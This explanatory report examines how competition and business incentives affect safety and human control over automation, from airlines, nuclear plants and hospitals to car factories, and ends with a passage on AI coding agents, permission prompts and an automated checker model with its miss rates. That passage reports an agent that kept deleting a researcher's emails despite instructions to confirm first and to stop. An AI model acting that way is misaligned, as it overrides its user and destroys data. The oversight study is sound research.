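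If Knight's technology team had had another way to handle customers' orders and a rule for disconnecting SMARS, it could have stopped the system first and looked for the fault afterwards. Kroll and colleagues likewise argue that an organisation has to agree beforehand to treat a concern as decisive, and that permission to raise it is not enough. But a backup system costs money every year and is rarely used, so managers looking for savings may remove it too.

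## Do stronger competition and faster rollout lower safety in general?

The Boeing, Uber and Knight Capital cases are famous because they ended badly. They help explain how a company can lose a safeguard, but not how often competition causes the loss. To find that out, researchers have to compare many firms or sites, including those where nothing went wrong.

### What accident cases leave out

Suppose firms launch 1,000 automated products, 800 against strong rivals and 200 without, and each launch has a 1% chance of disaster regardless of competition. We should expect eight disasters among the launches with strong rivals and two among the rest. Someone who studied only those ten disasters would find competitive pressure in eight of them and might well blame it, although it made no difference. To avoid this error, called selection bias, they would also need to study the other 990 launches,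 where competitive pressure was just as common.

Hindsight adds to the problem because investigators search a company's records for deadlines and cost targets after a crash. They would probably find plenty of both in the records of a successful product, but nobody has a reason to look. Studying only famous accidents can also make competition seem less harmful than it is. If rivalry led hospital suppliers to sell slightly confusing screens, staff on thousands of wards might make a few more errors each month without causing an accident that made the news.

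Economists have compared firms under different amounts of commercial pressure in several industries, but they measured outcomes such as accidents and emergency shutdowns, not how well people supervised machines, so their results apply to automation mainly by analogy. Studies of hospitals do cover a partly automated system, but they compare how hospitals introduced it rather than how many rivals each hospital had.

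### Financial pressure and deregulation

An airline short of money might save on maintenance, training or experienced staff. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) tested whether this leads to accidents, using data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Rose related each year's accidents to the airline's operating margin (its profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year, because an accident can itself reduce profits. The analysis allowed for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, riskier routes and general improvements over time.

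A profit margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level. The link was stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, so it probably doesn't arise just because some managers are good at both profit and safety. Among the smaller airlines, each extra percentage point of margin was associated with 2% to 3% fewer accidents, but there was no clear link among the largest airlines.

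Rose measured profits, which depend on much more than competition. Rose also found no increase in accident risk after Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978. Competition may therefore make some weaker firms less safe without making the whole industry more dangerous. This fits the case of cars, where Google and General Motors could afford to hold back a product and Tesla had less money to spare.

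A later study suggests that the link between profits and safety is more complicated. According to BYU (Brigham Young University), its researcher Madsen examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7% for every 10% that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction. If that is right, an airline just short of its target may be more tempted to save money on safety than one with no hope of reaching it.

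Nuclear power offers a more direct test of competition. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, US utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell electricity at market prices. Utilities kept the rest, and regulators set those utilities' prices to cover their costs. Some policymakers feared the new owners would neglect safety.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at those that were not, which removes the effect of any trend common to both groups. Safety did not get worse at the reactors that were sold, and it seems to have improved. They had fewer fires, serious enforcement actions and "initiating events" (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction), and workers received less radiation. Hausman cautions that the estimates are imprecise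 because such events are rare. The reactors also produced more electricity after the sales, so the improvement did not come from running them less.

Hausman's explanation is that competition made shutdowns more expensive for owners. A reactor costs little to run once built, so it earns a large profit every hour it runs. At $40 per megawatt-hour, for example, a 1,000-megawatt reactor would lose almost $1 million in sales for each day it stood idle. A utility whose regulated prices covered its costs had less to lose. Competition therefore gave owners more reason to prevent faults that stop a reactor.

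The evidence that safety improved is weaker than the evidence that it didn't decline. When Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods, the effect on initiating events became much smaller. It was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply, but a result that depends on two years is fragile. Neither analysis supports the fear of a general decline in safety, though they can't rule out a small one.

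Neither analysis could measure the risk of a meltdown. Hausman also notes that owners don't bear the full cost of a catastrophe, because the law limits their liability, and that the explanation depends on a strict regulator that can close unsafe plants. An owner that expects to close a plant soon has less reason to maintain it. Nuclear operators supervise complex automated systems, so the setting is closer to human-centred automation than most. But the sales changed who ran existing reactors without creating a race to launch new ones, so the results provide little evidence on whether competition makes a firm release a design too early.

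### When the reward is for leniency or speed

Owners of polluting cars want a garage that will pass their cars. In New York State, private garages carry out the emissions tests, and they can earn far more from a customer's later repairs than from the test. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages between 2007 and 2010 in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and controlled for the car's model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the neighbourhood.

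| Group of tests | Change in pass rate for each extra rival (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| All | +0.09 |
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 onwards | About 0 |
| Garages testing for more than a year | +0.07 |
| Garages in their first year of testing | +0.29 |

These effects are larger than they look because only 7% of cars failed. An extra rival led a garage to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first rival had about three times the effect of the average one.

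Bennett and colleagues did not observe cheating directly, and garages don't choose their locations at random, but the pattern is hard to explain in other ways. Garages run by organisations such as police departments and universities to test only their own vehicles did not become more lenient when they had more neighbours. Competition also had no visible effect on tests of cars from 2001 onwards, where the rules made a common trick harder. New garages, which had few regular customers and often closed within two years, responded most strongly to rivals.

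Even so, competition seems to explain only part of the cheating. One more rival adds about one percentage point, while Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that testers fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail.

More competition doesn't always encourage misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes a study in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms performed worse in their markets after misconduct, but the effect was significant only where they faced competition. Customers who disapprove of a company's conduct can switch only if a competitor sells the same thing. These findings are correlations, and injuries to a firm's own workers cost it more than pollution that harms other people. But the findings suggest that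 the effect of competition depends heavily on what customers want.

Neither study involves a race to finish first. The best evidence on such races comes from structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and get most of the credit if they publish first. They deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used each protein's characteristics to predict how many citations its structure would attract, then compared promising proteins (at the 90th percentile) with unpromising ones (at the 10th).

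Scientists were 60% more likely to be racing another team on promising proteins than on less promising ones. They rushed this more important work, finishing the structures more than two months sooner and at a quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower, a large difference.

Important proteins might also be harder to solve, which would lower quality even without a race. Hill and Stein tested this by looking at government-funded groups that were tasked with depositing a wide variety of structures and cared less about publishing first. In those groups, quality fell less as the importance of the protein rose, as one would expect if competition was part of the cause. They also ran a survey experiment across several sciences that varied how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who thought they had strong competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

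Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but usually by repeating the whole experiment, which cost about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Their study is the most relevant of these to the claim that competition makes firms deploy too early, but it is still an analogy. Scientists can replace a blurred protein structure later, but a company can't undo a crash by replacing the confusing cockpit display that caused it. Companies can also lose customers over poor quality, whereas a scientist with a famous discovery may not face a similar penalty.

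### Three hospitals and one ordering system

Doctors traditionally wrote orders for drugs and tests on paper. With computerised ordering, they type orders into a system that sends them to the pharmacy or laboratory and can warn of errors such as an unusual dose. Three American children's hospitals bought such a system from the same company, Cerner, within about five years, but reported very different results.

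| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introduced | 2002 | 2003 | 2007 |
| Patients studied | 1,942 children transferred from other hospitals | 2,533 intensive care admissions | About 97,500 discharges from the whole hospital |
| Period studied after introduction | 5 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| Death rate before | 2.80% | 4.22% | 1.01% |
| Death rate after | 6.57% | 3.46% | 0.72% |

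The Pittsburgh hospital switched over completely to the system in six days. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), who had expected the system to save lives, report in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* that 36 of the 548 children transferred to the hospital after the switch died. At the earlier death rate, about 15 would have died. After adjustment for other influences on mortality, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high as before the switch (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

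The hospital had changed how people worked as well as the software. According to Christopher Longhurst, then head of clinical computing at Stanford's children's hospital, Pittsburgh's doctors had previously written orders while a sick child was still on the way, but with the new system they had to wait until the child arrived (Healthcare Innovation, *CPOE and Patient Safety*, 2013). Han and colleagues found that entering an order also took longer than writing one by hand. At the same time, the hospital moved intensive-care drugs to a central pharmacy, further from the patients. Each of these changes could delay a drug that a child needed urgently.

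Some people in Pittsburgh rejected the finding. Fierce Healthcare's *UPMC rolls out CPOE system, critics watch closely* quotes a doctor there, Eugene Wiener, who did not believe that the system had killed a single patient and said medication errors had fallen every year. The system could have reduced medication errors and still caused deaths, because a correct drug can arrive too late. A hospital that counted only medication errors would have missed such delays.

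Seattle's managers consulted Pittsburgh before introducing the system. According to the US health agency's summary of *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006), the two hospitals worked out several changes together. Seattle prepared standard sets of orders that doctors could enter quickly, kept a way to get drugs in an emergency without the computer, and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. The study reported a fall in deaths that was too small to be statistically significant. Only 284 of its patients had come from another hospital, so it provides little evidence about such patients, the group that did badly in Pittsburgh.

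Stanford's project began in January 2006, and the system went live in November 2007. Staff customised it heavily, studied published research on earlier introductions and regularly reported 32 measures to the hospital's board. They included the number of deaths because of what had happened in Pittsburgh. Stanford Medicine (2010) reports that Longhurst and colleagues found a 20% fall in the adjusted death rate, or about 36 fewer deaths over 18 months. The confidence interval ran from 0.8% to 40%, so the true effect could have been close to nothing. The hospital had also changed its intensive care staffing and set up teams to respond quickly when a patient got worse, and Longhurst stressed that the study showed only a correlation.

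Longhurst thought faster treatment might be part of the explanation. Urgent drugs reached Stanford's patients 20% sooner after the change, while harm from medication errors, already rare, did not fall significantly. If delay was also the main problem in Pittsburgh, the same kind of software may have slowed treatment there while speeding it up at Stanford.

Stanford switched to its system on a single day, after almost two years of preparation, so Pittsburgh's six-day switch may not have been too fast in itself. The length of the switch may matter less than whether staff have already worked out how they will treat an urgent patient. The hospitals differed in too many ways for the comparison to show which preparation mattered most. Pittsburgh's study also ended after five months, and Longhurst said that the extra deaths all came in the first three, so some of the harm may have occurred while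 staff were still learning the system.

Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues, in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, asked seven experts to compare the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies. The experts judged the two "almost non-comparable" in design, and thought that results often depended more on the organisation than on the technology. Other studies found no change in mortality, including *Implementation of Computerized Physician Order Entry for Critical Patients*, which studied emergency patients. Pittsburgh became the best-known case because it went wrong, so selection bias affects the reputation of hospital software too. The Pittsburgh results show that a hasty introduction can be dangerous, but they don't show that hasty introductions are usually dangerous.

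### Why hospitals adopted the system

Rivalry played at most a small part in the Pittsburgh hospital's hurry. The hospital was responding to a 1999 report on medical errors and to a campaign by the Leapfrog Group, an organisation of large employers that buy health insurance. MDedge, a medical news outlet, quotes its aim of becoming "one of the first children's hospitals" in the country to order everything by computer. That suggests the hospital wanted prestige, but its leaders also believed the system would make patients safer.

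Most American hospitals adopted electronic records later, largely because the government paid them to. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered payments to hospitals and doctors that made "meaningful use" of them. At first, this included computerised ordering for more than 30% of patients on medication. Hospitals that started late got less money, and from 2015 those that did not comply lost part of their income from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people.

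Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals eligible for the payments with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric hospitals. Among eligible hospitals, the share with electronic records grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and by 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, annual growth rose from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The payments therefore seem to have added almost eight points a year. The estimate is rough because the two groups do different work, but hospitals had competed for patients long before 2011 and had adopted electronic records much more slowly.

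A subsidy with a deadline can hurry an organisation much as a rival can. Slowing competition would not have given these hospitals more time to prepare.

Hospitals also learned from one another's mistakes to an unusual degree. Pittsburgh's doctors published an embarrassing result, and its managers helped other hospitals avoid repeating it. A company that sells automation might be reluctant to give a competitor this kind of help.

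### When does competition help?

Even customers who can recognise safety will reward it only if they care about it. Car owners in New York could find out which garage was lenient, but the pollution mostly harmed other people, so better-informed customers would have made the problem worse. Airlines buying the 737 MAX similarly wanted pilots to need less training. Passengers care about safety but can hardly judge how well an airline maintains its aircraft, so a struggling airline can save money on maintenance without losing many bookings.

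Competition also seems less harmful when a failure quickly stops the firm's income. A nuclear reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. But a garage that passes a polluting car keeps the customer, and a biologist who publishes a rough protein structure still gets credit for being first. Most supervised automation is more like the garage, because poor supervision doesn't quickly stop sales. People keep buying a driver-assistance system even though some users look at their phones while driving, and a regulator may take years to act.

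Checking quality before release can help too. In New York, a stricter rule for newer cars eliminated the effect of competition. But scientists rushed their work on protein structures despite objective quality scores, because the main reward went to whoever published first. A test is therefore likely to protect safety only if somebody can refuse a product that fails, or if buyers will pay more for one that does well.

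Some problems are easy to find in advance. If Pittsburgh's staff had rehearsed receiving one very sick child, they would probably have discovered that nobody could order drugs before the ambulance arrived. But a rehearsal can't show how well the same staff would cope with a computer failure after years without paper orders.

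## Has human-centred automation ever been the better business?

If automation that keeps people skilled and in control always earned more, competing firms would adopt it without outside pressure. Car factories provide the best test of whether it earns more, because researchers have measured labour and defects at dozens of plants that build similar products with different amounts of automation.

### General Motors and Toyota

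In the 1980s GM tried to catch up with Japanese carmakers by automating. Its finance chief, Alan Smith, pointed out to colleagues in 1986 that the roughly $35 billion GM planned to spend on plants and equipment by 1989 would buy both Toyota and Nissan. In 1985 GM had opened a factory at Hamtramck, in Detroit, with about 260 robots. The Wall Street Journal reported that some of them had sprayed each other with paint and smashed into cars. GM's share of the US car market fell from about 46% in 1980 to about 35% in 1990.

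During the same years, GM and Toyota each owned half of New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), a much less automated plant in Fremont, California, which Toyota ran. It opened in 1984 in a factory that GM had closed two years earlier, and it had the same union and mostly the same workers. By the end of 1986 it was more than twice as productive as the old plant had been, though this comparison doesn't adjust for differences between the cars.

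John Krafcik, a former NUMMI engineer, compared the plant with a conventional GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, and Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan when he was a researcher at MIT. After adjusting for differences in the work, he found that Framingham needed about 31 hours of labour per car, NUMMI 19 and Takaoka 16. Framingham had roughly 130 assembly defects per 100 cars, compared with 45 at each of the other two plants.

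Workers at NUMMI could stop the assembly line with a cord that ran above it, according to Autoblog's *This is How Toyota Taught GM How To Build Cars*. The first pull called a team leader, which made it easy to ask for help. The line stopped only if the two of them couldn't fix the problem quickly enough. GM executives thought it was insane to let workers stop the line, even though a defect costs more to repair after other workers have built the rest of the car around it.

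Toyota's machines could stop themselves too. The practice goes back to the founding family's looms, which stopped when a thread broke, so one weaver could tend many looms without watching each closely. This avoids much of the vigilance problem, because the machine alerts someone as soon as it detects a problem. The approach works because a loom, unlike an airliner, can stop safely at any moment.

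### Was it the robots, the managers or the training?

In *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing* (1992), John Paul MacDuffie and Krafcik extended the comparison to 62 plants around the world and distinguished two ways of running a factory. Mass-production plants gave workers narrow jobs and kept large stocks of parts and plenty of repair space, so that a fault in one place didn't stop work elsewhere. Lean plants kept little in reserve, which exposed faults quickly, and trained workers to find and fix them. The study measured automation as the share of direct production steps done by machine, and split the plants into those above and below the average of 24%.

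| Type of plant | Labour hours per car | Defects per 100 cars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mass production, low automation | 41 | 104 |
| Mass production, high automation | 30 | 79 |
| Lean, low automation (very few plants) | 35 | 73 |
| Lean, high automation | 22 | 49 |

Lean plants did better than mass-production plants at both levels of automation, using six to eight fewer hours per car. But automation made a larger difference to hours, with highly automated plants using 11 to 13 fewer per car than less automated ones. Organisation mattered slightly more than automation for quality, with a difference of about 30 defects compared with about 25.

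MacDuffie and Krafcik concluded that plants need a lean system to use high levels of automation effectively. These averages don't support so strong a claim, since the more automated mass-production plants also saved a lot of labour. The benefits of lean organisation and automation seem mostly to add together. The best plants provide stronger evidence for the claim. The six that combined very high productivity with very high quality had automated 36% of their steps, not much more than the roughly 30% at the next best plants. But they scored 82 out of 100 for lean organisation, compared with 54 at other plants that were above average on both measures. All six were Japanese-owned, including two in North America.

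The study can't isolate the effect of training, because its score for lean organisation combined training with teamwork, hiring, pay, stock levels and other practices. Plants with newer car designs also did better, probably because the cars were easier to build.

Most of NUMMI's workers came from the old plant, which shows that the workforce wasn't to blame for that plant's poor results. Toyota changed almost everything else. It brought its own managers and a car it had designed, and sent about 450 team and group leaders to Japan for three weeks of training. When sales fell in 1988, it gave surplus workers training and improvement projects instead of laying them off. The workers had also lost their jobs once before, which may have made them more willing to cooperate.

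American carmakers later closed most of the gap. By 1993 their plants averaged 20 hours and 61 defects, compared with 18.2 hours and 56 defects at Japanese-owned plants in North America. They did this without adopting Toyota's kind of teamwork, so the teamwork may not have been essential. Hours and defects also don't measure profit, since a plant can cut hours by spending more on machines than it saves on labour.

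### Tesla fills the same factory with robots

NUMMI closed in 2010, and Tesla bought the building. In July 2017 Elon Musk expected Tesla to build 20,000 of its new Model 3 cars in December. It built 2,425 in the last three months of the year. Tesla had tried to automate much of final assembly, where workers fit seats, cables and trim. Other carmakers had mostly limited robots to welding and painting, because robots handle soft or loosely placed parts badly.

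In April 2018 Musk said that excessive automation at Tesla had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated". Tesla had removed a complicated network of conveyors. One robot had struggled to pick up fibreglass mats and place them on battery packs, until engineers tested the cars without the mats and found that the mats made no difference. Tesla reached its target of 5,000 cars a week at the end of June, six months late, after replacing some machines with people and building an extra assembly line in a tent.

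Excessive automation was only part of Tesla's problem. The first serious delays were in battery production in Nevada, and the tent added capacity as well as people. Tesla's later factories are highly automated and have made money, so its main mistake may have been automating too much before the process was stable. People were valuable in the tent because they could cope with changing parts and methods. That is a good reason to keep people in a new process, but it doesn't show that a firm profits from helping them supervise machines.

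### A factory built around craft

Toyota gave workers some control over their methods, but most still repeated a standard task about once a minute. Mike Cooley, the engineer who worried about deskilling, wanted automation to support much broader skills. Volvo came closer to this at Uddevalla in Sweden, where small teams assembled whole cars from 1989.

In a comparison debated in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Point/Counterpoint*, researchers Paul Adler and Robert Cole found that Volvo's Uddevalla plant needed 40 hours per car, while NUMMI needed 21. They blamed Uddevalla's design. Christian Berggren, a Swedish researcher, replied that the plant was young and improving quickly, and that Volvo closed it in 1993 because falling sales had left the company with too many factories. Uddevalla might have narrowed the gap, but closing the gap would have meant cutting its hours per car almost in half.

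### The human-centred lathe

The most direct trial of Cooley's ideas began with a lathe in Manchester. On a conventional computer-controlled lathe of the time, a programmer in an office wrote the cutting instructions, and a machinist loaded the metal and watched. In 1981 Howard Rosenbrock proposed a manufacturing system "in which operators are not subordinate to machines". His group developed a lathe that the machinist could program on the shop floor. The machinist tried out and corrected the cuts on the first part before the computer repeated them, and so kept using the skill needed to spot a bad cut.

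The European Commission then funded a larger version as project 1217 of ESPRIT, its research programme in information technology. Felix Rauner, one of the researchers, set out the theory behind it with colleagues, arguing that both social purposes and technical possibilities shape technology, so engineers could choose to develop automation that relied on skill.

According to CORDIS, the partners built a network of personal computers that linked design, planning and production in small and medium-sized factories, using existing software wherever they could. They demonstrated it at three sites:

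- At Rolls-Royce's Leavesden plant, a group of computer-controlled lathes had overhead machinery to load them and a computer to coordinate the work.
- At a factory near Portsmouth, the cable company BICC ran a small production group making electrical connectors.
- At the University of Bremen, staff could schedule work from the shop floor, and could draw a part by hand, discuss it and send the sketch to a computer-aided design system.

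The partners proved that the equipment could work in a factory and expected to sell products and services based on it during 1990, but the approach never became common. CORDIS gives no figures for output, scrap or cost compared with conventional automation, so a factory manager had little evidence that buying it would pay. CORDIS also warned that a company installing such a system for the first time would need significant changes to its organisation, culture, training and finances. A conventional machine was easier to buy because it required fewer of these changes. Rolls-Royce closed the Leavesden plant in 1993 as part of wider cuts, ending any chance of a long trial there.

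Cooley blamed the resistance on managers who wanted control over their workers, which may explain some of it. But machine-tool companies did sell the part of the idea that was easiest to use. In 1981, the Japanese firm Mazak introduced a control that machinists could program at the machine. In the United States, Southwestern Industries developed ProtoTRAK after a veteran machinist refused to use a new computer-controlled mill, as Modern Machine Shop's *From Manual Mills to Hybrid CNC* recounts. ProtoTRAK combines manual and computer control, and workshops still use it.

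ProtoTRAK suits toolrooms, which make single parts or small batches. For a single part, sending the job to an office programmer can take longer than having a machinist make it. For a factory making 50,000 identical parts, the cost of programming matters much less, and so does the machinist's judgement once the program works. Operator control therefore did sell, but mostly as a machine feature, without the wider factory changes that Rosenbrock and Cooley wanted.

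### Robots and injuries in warehouses

In many of Amazon's warehouses, robots bring shelves to workers, who no longer walk long distances to find items. Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025), in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, compared injuries at Amazon's robotic and conventional warehouses in the late 2010s. Robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries (those that made people miss work) and 77% more non-severe ones, such as strains that led to lighter duties.

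Other reports seem to contradict Burtch and colleagues' finding that severe injuries fall with robots. Up News Info's *Amazon warehouse robots 'increase staff injuries'* (2020) reports that an investigation by the Center for Investigative Reporting found serious injuries were about 50% more common at warehouses with robots. But the investigation counted an injury as serious if it led to either time off or restricted duties. If 100 workers at a conventional warehouse had two injuries a year that caused missed work and four that didn't, Burtch and colleagues' percentages would give 1.2 and 7.1 with robots. The total would rise by 38% even though injuries that caused missed work fell.

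The classification depends partly on the employer, who can offer an injured worker light duties instead of time off. If robotic warehouses did this more often, severe injuries would appear to fall and minor ones to rise, though people were hurt just as badly.

The faster pace of work probably accounts for part of the increase in minor injuries. Carrier Management (2020) reports that Amazon expected workers to handle about 100 items an hour in traditional warehouses and as many as 400 in robotic ones. Burtch and colleagues found evidence that this pace contributed to the injuries. Amazon could have used some of the time saved on walking to give people slower or more varied work, but would have given up some of the extra output.

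Robots can also look safer or more dangerous depending on whether injuries are counted per worker or per item. In the example above, if each worker handles three times as many items, injuries rise by 38% per worker but fall by 54% per item. A warehouse that hires fewer people to move the same goods may therefore injure fewer people in total while making each remaining job more dangerous.

Amazon disputes that robots make its warehouses less safe. It says its robotic sites had lower rates of both overall injuries and lost-time injuries than its other sites in 2022. Amazon's figures are more recent than Burtch and colleagues' data, but the two groups of sites may also differ in age and in what they handle.

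Safer work can still be worse in other ways. For *Unfulfilled*, Kowalski (2025) surveyed more than 1,500 hourly workers at 16 warehouses run by one American retailer, which used robots, conveyors or hand-pulled carts. People who worked with robots were less satisfied, had less say over decisions and were more likely to want to leave than those who used carts. They gave similar answers to people who worked with conveyors. Workers weren't randomly assigned to warehouses, but they did the same jobs for the same company, which makes the comparison more informative than most.

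*Automation and Diverging Health Risks* (Ang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a different pattern across the United States, estimating that 10% more exposure to industrial robots reduced nonfatal injuries by 0.9% but increased fatal ones by 1.3%. For 1996 to 2010, that meant about 33,000 fewer nonfatal injuries and 42 more deaths a year. The researchers valued the avoided injuries at $1.9 billion a year and the deaths at $262 million to $516 million, so the overall effect on safety was positive. The rise in deaths is less certain than the fall in injuries, because workplace deaths are rare and the researchers compared whole states. They also found a significant increase in deaths involving tools and ladders, which is hard to connect directly to robots.

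### Can a profitable machine be a waste?

Automation can make the economy less productive even when it increases a firm's profit. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) study jobs that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, for instance because of a union contract or licensing rule. Economists call the extra pay a rent.

Suppose a worker earns $27 an hour but would produce $20 an hour in the next best job, and a machine can do the same work for $25 an hour. The firm saves $2 an hour by using the machine. But the economy spends $25 on work that would have cost it only $20 in lost output elsewhere, so it loses $5 an hour. If the machine cost $15 an hour, both the firm and the economy would gain. This waste happens only when the machine costs less than the worker's wage but more than the worker could produce elsewhere.

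Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation in the United States between 1980 and 2016 displaced workers from jobs paying about 35% more than they could otherwise earn. The cost savings raised productivity by 3% over the period, but the loss of these jobs cancelled 60% to 90% of that gain. As the theory predicts, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles of each affected group.

This gives firms a reason to remove well-paid operators even when the replacement is no better. A monopolist paying the same wages would have the same reason, so it doesn't depend on competition. Flight engineers were an attractive target because of their wages, although removing them doesn't seem to have made flying less safe.

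The estimates depend on how much of the extra pay is a rent. If workers earn more because they have skills that researchers can't see, or because the work is unpleasant, then the firm's saving is a real saving for the economy. Acemoglu and Restrepo adjust for unpleasant conditions and use several measures of rents, including how rarely people quit, but hidden skill is hard to rule out. They also assume that the extra pay stays the same when a machine becomes available. If the worker in the example accepted $24 to keep the job, the firm would have no reason to buy the machine. They acknowledge that in some models of wage bargaining, wages adjust in this way and avoid the inefficiency.

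Some industries may also automate too little. ITIF, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues in *Why Policymakers Should Support Robotic Automation to Solve the Productivity Crunch* (2023) that American warehouses have been slow to adopt robots because they are expensive and hard to fit into old buildings. It reports that labour productivity in warehousing had fallen by 35%, and expects robots to improve safety as well as output. Burtch and colleagues' results support only half of the safety claim. Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures are averages for past automation, so their argument and ITIF's could both be right about different industries.

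*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a kind of excessive automation that does require competition. Laid-off workers spend less, so every firm that sells to them loses sales. If ten equal rivals share those customers, a firm whose layoffs reduce spending by $100 loses $10 of sales and its rivals lose $90. Each firm ignores its rivals' losses, so together they can automate so much that all of them earn less profit. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and automate less. This result is theoretical. The effect would be small in an industry whose workers buy little of what it makes, unless many industries automated at once.

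### When does it pay?

A firm usually has to pay for training and better controls before it sees any benefit. Suppose these cost $6,000 per worker, and handling an unusual case well saves the firm $50. A worker who handles 100 such cases a year saves it $5,000, so the investment pays for itself in just over 14 months. With only ten cases a year, it would take 12 years. Toolrooms and car assembly lines have frequent unusual cases, so they can recover the cost much sooner than a plant where almost nothing goes wrong.

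The worker also has to stay long enough for the firm to recover its investment. The New York Times estimated in 2021 that Amazon replaced the equivalent of its entire hourly workforce about every eight months. At that rate, the $6,000 investment would save only about $3,300 before the average worker left. NUMMI's promise to avoid layoffs made its training more valuable, because trained people were more likely to stay. A firm with high turnover could improve its jobs so that people stayed longer, but it would have to pay for the improvements before it benefited from them.

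Customers must also be able to recognise the quality they are paying for. NUMMI built nearly identical cars for Toyota and for GM's Chevrolet division, and the Toyota version sold in larger numbers and at a higher price. Buyers trusted Toyota's reputation, so GM earned less from the same workmanship. Customers could more easily see the benefit of GM's later driver-monitoring camera, which let them take their hands off the wheel.

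These conditions don't hold for the rare failures that supervision is often meant to catch. If a worker meets one serious failure in 100 years of work and stays for ten, the same $6,000 is worth spending only if handling that failure well saves more than $60,000. Preventing an air crash saves far more than that, but a firm may not expect to bear the loss. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites work by Bastani and Cachon which found that as AI becomes more reliable, giving people enough incentive to oversee it effectively becomes prohibitively expensive.

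## Are people still in control of AI agents at work?

AI agents are common in software development but still rare in most other work, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Programmers are also unusually well placed to supervise an agent, because they understand the material it works on, can test the result, and can undo most of its mistakes. If programmers can't keep control, an accountant or a hospital manager with a similar tool will probably find it harder.

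### How an agent asks for permission

A coding agent is a language model connected to an ordinary program that carries out the actions the model chooses, such as reading or changing a file or running a command. The program can pause before an action and show it to the user, who can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and let similar actions run without being asked again. Pausing for approval is level 5 on Sheridan's scale, where the machine acts only if the person agrees.

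The program enforces the pause, so it works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. Only telling the model to ask first is much weaker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

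Approving an agent's actions is a separate job from reviewing the finished code. A command can delete data or reveal a password without leaving a trace in the code, so a programmer who later reads every line could still miss it.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before running any command or changing any file, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users who found this tedious could approve types of command in advance, run the agent in a sandbox (a closed-off area where it can do little damage), or switch off the checks. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the sandbox took effort to maintain, switching off the checks left users unprotected, and users who kept the prompts accepted 93% of them. Anthropic attributed this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention when a machine keeps asking them to approve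 its actions.

### Replacing the prompt with a second model

In March 2026 Anthropic offered an alternative called auto mode, in which a second AI model handles most approvals. The agent can read files and edit its own project freely. The second model checks almost everything else and blocks actions that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for, so the agent has to find another way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program prompts the user. Auto mode moves Claude Code from level 5 to about level 7 or 8, because the user can still watch what the agent does but no longer has to approve it first.

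At launch, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a clear improvement for people who had switched off the checks, but arguably worse for anyone who read every prompt carefully.

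Five months later Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures suggesting that few people were reading the prompts carefully. By then users were approving 97% of them, and 62% of users had at some point either switched off the checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, the commands most able to do damage. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps.

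If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. To find out whether people would block a dangerous command, someone has to show them one and see what they do.

### What the test found

Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research company. The testers worked with Claude Code in a practice environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. It then gave the same commands to the automated checker.

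| Who stopped the dangerous command | Number of commands |
| --- | --- |
| Both the person and the checker | 137 |
| Only the checker | 800 |
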